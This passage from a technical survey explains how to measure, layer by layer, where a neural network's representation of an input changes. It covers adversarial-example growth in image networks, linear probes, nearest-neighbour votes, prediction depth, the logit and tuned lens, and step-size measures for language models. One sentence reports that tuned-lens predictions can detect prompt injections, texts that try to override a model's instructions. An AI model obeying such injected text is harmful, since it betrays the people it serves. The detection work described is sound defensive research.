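E_i = ‖L_i(x′) − L_i(x)‖ / ‖L_i(x)‖

They averaged this over 30 altered images in Inception v3, a network for classifying photographs, with randomly noised images as a baseline. They were studying why a denoising program did not protect the network. For the stronger attacks in one test set, the program reduced the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining difference grew progressively through the layers, and at the top it was almost as large as the difference caused by the original attack and far larger than the one caused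 by random noise. The size of a change in the pixels is therefore a poor guide to its size in later layers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also describes the growth as gradual, but illustrates it with individual activation maps rather than measuring it.

An average over images can't show whether individual images jump or change gradually. Suppose each of ten images jumps from 0 to 1 at a different one of ten steps. The average rises by 0.1 at every step and looks gradual. The user therefore has to measure the change at each step for each image before averaging.

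Yun and colleagues did this without a projection. For each image and its changed version, they computed the squared difference d_i in each layer, divided by the number of units, and then the growth from one layer to the next:

A_i = d_(i+1) / (d_i + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. The tests covered four networks on each of three sets of photographs, with four kinds of attack. The limit for each step was three standard deviations above the average growth for harmless changes (cropping, mirroring and random noise). At any step, 3.6% of harmless changes exceeded the limit, compared with 87.5% of attacks. In an attacked image, the largest A_i made up an average of 70% of the sum of A_i over all steps.

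The location of the largest growth varied. The two figures in a table cell are for the smaller and the larger network. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data | Networks | Attacks above the limit | Share of largest step | Most frequent location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% | Last hidden layer to output |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% | Last hidden layer to output |
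| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% | Input to first stage |

This is the best evidence here that growth is often concentrated, but the 70% overstates how sudden it is. It is a share of the sum of the growth factors, whereas the total growth is their product. If seven steps each double the difference and an eighth multiplies it by 20, the eighth accounts for 59% of the sum (20 out of 34) but only 38% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Yun and colleagues also give the share only for attacks, so it isn't clear how concentrated the growth is for harmless changes. Most of their steps cover a whole stage of several layers,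 within which the growth could be gradual.

How often images exceed the limit also depends on the attack. Almost every image altered by projected gradient descent, the attack used for the activation profiles, exceeded it at some step. For two other attacks, between a fifth and a quarter of the images never did. Yun and colleagues describe concentrated growth as a hypothesis that depends on the setting, not a general property of adversarial examples.

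The attacker's target can also affect where the difference appears. *Ensemble everything everywhere (2024)* trains a separate classifier on the activations of each of many layers in a 152-layer network. Attacks on early or final layers mainly damage the predictions from layers near the target. Standard attacks target the network's output, so a late jump may partly reflect that choice of target. Training may also matter. Valentim and colleagues, who found sharp late changes on t-SNE maps, could not reproduce their results for the larger network after retraining it.

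Neighbourhoods can also change unevenly in ordinary images. Gafvert and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 10,000 photographs in a 104-layer network. The estimate rose from 32 at the input to 93 at the end of the first group of blocks, then fell to 8 in the last layer before the class probabilities. They suggest that the network folds the data, making neighbours of images that were far apart. Schulte and Rügamer's criticism of such estimates makes this explanation doubtful, and Gafvert and colleagues did not count how many neighbours changed.

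Their estimates do show that neighbour lists change easily. An estimate of 93 means that an image's second-nearest neighbour is typically only about 0.7% farther away than its nearest, compared with about 9% for an estimate of 8. In the middle of the network, a very small change in the activations can therefore replace some of an image's neighbours, which is enough for UMAP to move the image across the line.

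In *Hierarchical Nucleation in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet form broad groups of related classes in earlier layers, and groups for single classes only near the output, in a sharp transition. An altered panda image cannot visibly group with kelpies until the network has separated kelpies from pandas, so a late diverging point may show where the classes separate rather than where the attack takes effect. Comparing the profiles of ordinary pandas and kelpies would help distinguish the two explanations.

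## Per-layer numbers whose scale has a fixed meaning

An input's position on a projected axis is meaningful only relative to the other inputs on that axis. If the user chooses a question in advance, each layer can instead give a number that is meaningful by itself, such as the probability that an image is a 0 or the share of its neighbours that are 9s. Plotting these numbers against depth also gives one line per input.

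### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a single layer while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes

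class probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where training chooses the weights W and the constants b, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With only two classes, such as 0 and 9, a single score is enough:

s = w · h + b

This score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. Suppose a layer has two units, and its probe has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. An image with activations (2, 1) scores 3.5, which corresponds to a 97% probability that the image shows a 0. An altered copy with activations (1, 3) scores −0.5, which corresponds to 38%. At any layer, a score of zero means that the probe assigns the two classes equal probability.

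A probe's score is also a projection onto a line, but the probe uses the direction that best separates the labelled classes, whereas PCA uses the direction in which the activations vary most. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the random seed matters little.

Alain and Bengio trained probes after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The error on new photographs was 99% at the input, 87% after the fourth block, 77% after the eighth, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Because the error is an average over photographs, it doesn't show whether the probes' results for a single photograph change suddenly.

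An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, in a small, untrained digit network with random weights, probes on later layers lowered the error from 8% to 2%. The Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, also warns that probes may not reflect how a model performs the task it was trained for.

Wide layers can also make probe scores misleading. A linear probe with 3,920 inputs can normally fit any labelling of 2,000 images perfectly, even a random one, while a probe with 40 inputs cannot. If the user plotted scores for the same background images used to train the probes, the widest layer would seem to separate the classes best. The scores therefore have to come from images that were not used for training. Alain and Bengio also suggest reducing the number of inputs, for instance by pooling each map to one value.

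Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, object that a probe's accuracy depends on the added classifier as well as the layer. They instead standardise each unit, subtract the average distance between classes from the average distance within them, and correct for the number of units. The result is 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for perfectly separated classes. It is −0.72 for two clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1) if the points have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, and −0.14 if the standard deviation is 1.

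This scale allows comparison between layers of different widths, which Schilling and colleagues consider impossible with projections. In simple networks trained on CIFAR-10, class separation did not improve over the first five layers and sometimes got worse, while for MNIST it improved from the start. But the number describes a whole labelled set, so it cannot be used to find the layer at which a single image separates from its class.

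### Votes among the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour votes need labels but no training. For each layer i, the user finds the k training images closest to an input x and computes

v_i(x, c) = (number of those k images in class c) / k

A value of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the neighbours belong to class c, however wide the layer is. Vote shares also change more smoothly than UMAP positions. In the earlier example, an image crossed almost the whole line when the number of its 15 neighbours in class A fell from nine to six. Its vote share for A would fall only from 0.6 to 0.4.

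Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use such votes to judge whether the training data support a prediction. They find the 75 nearest training images in each layer by cosine similarity, and count the votes against a candidate class j over all layers:

α(x, j) = Σ_i (neighbours in layer i that are not in class j)

The method makes the same count for a separate set of labelled calibration images, using each image's correct class. The support for class j is the share of calibration images with at least as many opposing votes as x has against class j. The method predicts the class with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility. Suppose an image in a four-layer network has 60 opposing votes out of 300 against the predicted class. If only 15 of 750 calibration images have 60 or more, the credibility is 2%.

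The predictions were about as accurate as the network's own: 99.1% against the network's 99.2% for MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% for photographs of house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% for traffic signs. The method was more useful on unfamiliar images, such as rotated ones or images from another dataset. Credibility was below 10% for these images, while the network still gave its answer a probability of 20% to 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also found mislabeled images in the test sets by looking at cases where the "wrong" class had high credibility.

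Adding up the votes across layers hides where they change. An altered image might have only neighbours from its true class in the first two of four layers and only neighbours from the wrong class in the last two. Another image might have an even split in every layer. Both have 150 votes against each class, but only the first has a clear change of class. A profile should therefore show each layer's votes separately.

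Votes don't show how close the neighbours are. Even an image far from all the others has 75 nearest neighbours, and they may all belong to one class. To show how far away the image is, the user can also plot the distance to the neighbours, or the distance to the nearest class mean in units of that class's spread. Votes also tend to favour large classes over small ones.

Several detectors of adversarial examples combine such distance scores from many layers. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2023) tested three detectors on two types of network, three image datasets and four attacks. How well each detector worked depended on the layer and the attack, and different detectors tended to catch different images. A score can therefore have a clear meaning in every layer and still fail to detect an attack in some layers.

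### The layer where a prediction settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reduce the votes to one layer number, the prediction depth. They take a vote at the network's input, after selected layers and at its output, each time choosing the most common class among an image's 30 nearest training images. The prediction depth is the first of these points from which every vote matches the network's final answer. If the votes at points 0 to 5 are 4, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9 and the network answers 9, the prediction depth is 4. The votes for 9 at points 1 and 2 don't count because the vote returns to 4 at point 3.

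For an altered image, this is the first layer from which the wrong class wins every vote. It resembles a diverging point but has an exact definition and requires no projection. It also measures something slightly different from a diverging point, because an image and its altered copy can move far apart while both stay among images of the same class.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image datasets, leaving out a random tenth of the training images each time. An image's prediction depth was similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across architectures. Networks were more likely to classify images with a low depth correctly, and an attacker had to change those images more to cause an error. In another test, an image's depth in one network predicted how much 24 other networks would agree on its class.

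Predictions that settled late often depended on the random seed and on which images were left out of training. This is a reason for caution about late diverging points, because after retraining, the same image may settle in another class and an attack may take a different route through the layers.

The training method also affects the depth. Baldock and colleagues used four methods to train networks to distinguish horses from deer. One method produced networks that barely favoured the class they predicted and whose layers grouped the animals accurately only near the output. These networks were about 70% accurate, compared with 84% to 88% for the others, so the late grouping may partly reflect poorer learning.

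Prediction depth can exaggerate small changes because it uses only the winning class. If the vote between two classes goes from 16–14 to 14–16, the winner changes even though only two neighbours have been replaced. A plot of the vote shares would show how small the change was.

### Changes of class in altered images

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, use the whole sequence of winning classes to detect attacks. They reduce each layer to at most 100 principal components and take a vote among five neighbours. For ordinary images, they estimate the probability P_i that the winning class changes between layers i − 1 and i. The score of a new image is

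Σ_i log P_i, over steps where the class changes, plus Σ_i log(1 − P_i), over the other steps

Suppose the class changes in 30%, 10% and 2% of ordinary images at three successive steps. An image that changes class only at the first step scores −1.33, while one that changes only at the last scores −4.37. The second image is much less likely to be ordinary, because an ordinary image's class has usually stopped changing by then.

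Katzir and Elovici tested this on images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The area under the curve was 0.91 for MNIST and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. The score was almost uncorrelated with the size of the alteration (correlation 0.009). The attack targeted only the classifier, so the test does not cover an attacker who also tries to make the sequence of classes look normal.

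Ordinary images that the network misclassified made up 6.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images but 30–40% of the false alarms, and they too tended to change class in the last ten layers. When Katzir and Elovici left out misclassified images, the area under the curve rose to 0.95. A late change of class may therefore be a sign of error in general rather than of an attack. Activation profiles of ordinary misclassified images would be a useful comparison for the altered 0 and the altered panda.

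In most layers of the CIFAR-10 network, not just at one late step, altered images were more likely than ordinary ones to change class. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a single diverging point. It may partly be noise, though, because with five neighbours an image near the boundary between two classes can easily switch back and forth.

### Reading words from a language model's layers

The last step of a language model turns a vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies this step to the vectors of earlier layers. It can do so because transformers have residual connections, so the vector keeps the same width throughout. For layer l, with vector h_l, the logit lens gives

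softmax( LayerNorm(h_l) · W_U )

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and W_U is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens. In effect, the remaining layers add nothing. After the prompt "The capital of France is", a user could plot the probability of "Paris" at every layer. A difference of 2 between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" means that "Paris" is about 7.4 times as probable (e²), whichever layer it comes from.

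This works reasonably well for GPT-2, an early language model, but not for all models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the readout makes no sense before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the most probable token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read.

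The readout can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared each layer's averages with those of the final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the discrepancy was about 4 to 5 bits. The discrepancy between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was only 0.0068 bits. A rising curve for "Paris" may therefore only reflect this bias shrinking in later layers. One cause is that layers may represent the same information in different directions, while the logit lens decodes every layer as if it were the last.

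Belrose and colleagues correct for this with the tuned lens, which first transforms the vector:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens_l(A_l h_l + b_l)

For each layer, training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l so that the readout matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This takes up to about 66 million tokens of text per lens but no labels, because the model's own output is the target. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was less biased. A lens trained for the base model LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it.

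The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 90% at layer 10, the answer is already predictable from that layer, but it is not necessarily fixed there. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens uses the same information as the model by removing the directions that most influenced the lens's output. Removing them also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

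Belrose and colleagues report that the predictions across layers can be used to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions, often with near-perfect accuracy. They also found that predictions tend to settle in later layers for examples that take many training steps to learn, as Baldock and colleagues had found for images.

But both lenses show only what a vector implies about the next token. If a model is about to begin its answers to two very different prompts with "I", the curves for "I" may be almost the same even if their vectors are far apart in every layer.

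### The size and angle of each step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, measure how far a language model's representation of its answer moves from one layer to the next. They average the vectors of all the answer's tokens in each layer. If h_l is this average, each step has a size and an angle:

M_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

A_l = arccos( h_l · h_(l+1) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+1)‖) )

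To compare answers, they divide each size by the direct distance from the first vector to the last, and each angle by the angle between those two vectors. They then average both over all steps.

Suppose a path starts at (1, 0), passes through (1, 1) and ends at (0, 1). Each step has size 1 and the direct distance is 1.41, so the average relative size is 0.71. If the path passes through (3, 3) instead, the average relative size is 2.55. In both cases, each step turns by 45 degrees out of a total of 90. Multiplying the average relative size by the number of steps gives the length of the whole path divided by the direct distance. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and higher for longer detours.

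In Qwen2-7B, Wang and colleagues found larger relative steps and smaller relative angles for correct answers than for wrong ones. They combined the two measures into two scores. The first subtracts the relative angle from the relative size. The second treats each step as an arrow of length M_l and direction A_l, averages the arrows, and uses the length of the average. Neither score requires labels or training.

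They tested both scores on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the average area under the curve for distinguishing correct from wrong answers. The last column gives the best average among ten other methods that need no labels, such as measuring how uncertain the model's output is.

| Task | Size minus angle | Average arrow | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
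| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The scores beat the alternatives on average, but outside mathematics they are only moderately better than chance. Wang and colleagues write that the two groups of answers do not overlap in size and angle. This is hard to reconcile with an area under the curve of 0.63 for the same model's answers to knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues also liken the longer paths to deliberate human thought, but the experiments don't test that comparison.

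Combining the measures can work worse than using one alone. On mathematics problems answered by Qwen1.5-7B, size minus angle scored 0.38, so it ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than the reverse. Step size alone scored 0.75 and the average arrow 0.77, which suggests that subtracting the angles caused the low score.

In a comparison with two trained detectors on Llama3-8B, training on labels helped on the detector's own training dataset but not on other tasks. ITI, which was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, scored 0.83 there, compared with 0.75 for the average arrow. On two sets of mathematics problems and one that requires applying theorems, both trained detectors scored only 0.44 to 0.51, while the step scores reached 0.60 to 0.75.

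Step measures can fail to show that two inputs have separated. If the activations for both inputs start at (1, 1) and one moves to (4, 1) while the other moves to (1, 4), each takes a step of size 3 and turns by 31 degrees. The two profiles are identical, although the activations are now 4.2 apart. Step measures also require neighbouring layers of equal width, which rules out many convolutional networks.

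Wang and colleagues draw the average paths of correct and wrong answers on a two-dimensional PCA map and calculate the scores from the full vectors, so they don't use a one-dimensional projection. The comparisons of harmful and harmless prompts described earlier also mostly use full vectors, measuring the angles between them. The exception is *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which projects onto a learned harm direction and so gives a one-dimensional scale with a fixed meaning.

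### Comparison with projected profiles

The table compares the methods for a network that has already been trained. Retraining the network could change any of the numbers.

| Method | Needs labels or training? | What the number means | Can it show unexpected groups? | Effect of random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Both | Probability of a class | No | Small |
| Neighbour votes | Labels | Share of neighbours in a class | Only by looking at the neighbours | None if the search is exact |
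| Logit lens | Neither | Probability of the next token, with possible bias | Only through unexpected tokens | None |
| Tuned lens | Training, no labels | Estimate of the final probability of a token | Only through unexpected tokens | Probably small |
| Step size and angle | Neither | How far a layer moves the input | No | None |
| Activation profile with UMAP | Neither | Position relative to the background | Yes, if the line keeps them apart | Can be large |

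With a fixed scale, we could answer the question about the altered 0 that the drawing of 0s and 9s left open. If the altered 0's 30 nearest neighbours in the third convolutional layer were two 0s, fourteen 4s and fourteen 9s, the votes would show that it had moved away from the 0s but was no closer to the 9s than to the 4s. The votes would also be the same on every run.

This works because the user already knows which classes matter. A probe for ten digits has to divide its probability among those ten, even when the image resembles none of them. A projection does not require the user to choose classes in advance. Suppose the 7s written with a crossbar form a separate group in some layer, and an altered 1 moves into it. A probe would show only that the image had become more like a 7. On a projected axis, the crossed 7s might form a separate band, and the user could look at the images in that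 band to see what they have in common.

This is even more useful for language models, where a collection of prompts may have no obvious classes. The prompts might group by topic, language or surrounding template, and the user may not have thought to label any of these.

A band on the line may still be an artefact of the projection. Once the user has a guess about what a band contains, a probe or a neighbour vote can test it. The test should use new inputs, labelled according to the guess rather than their position on the line. With the original inputs, a flexible probe could reproduce the band even if it were only an accident of the sample.
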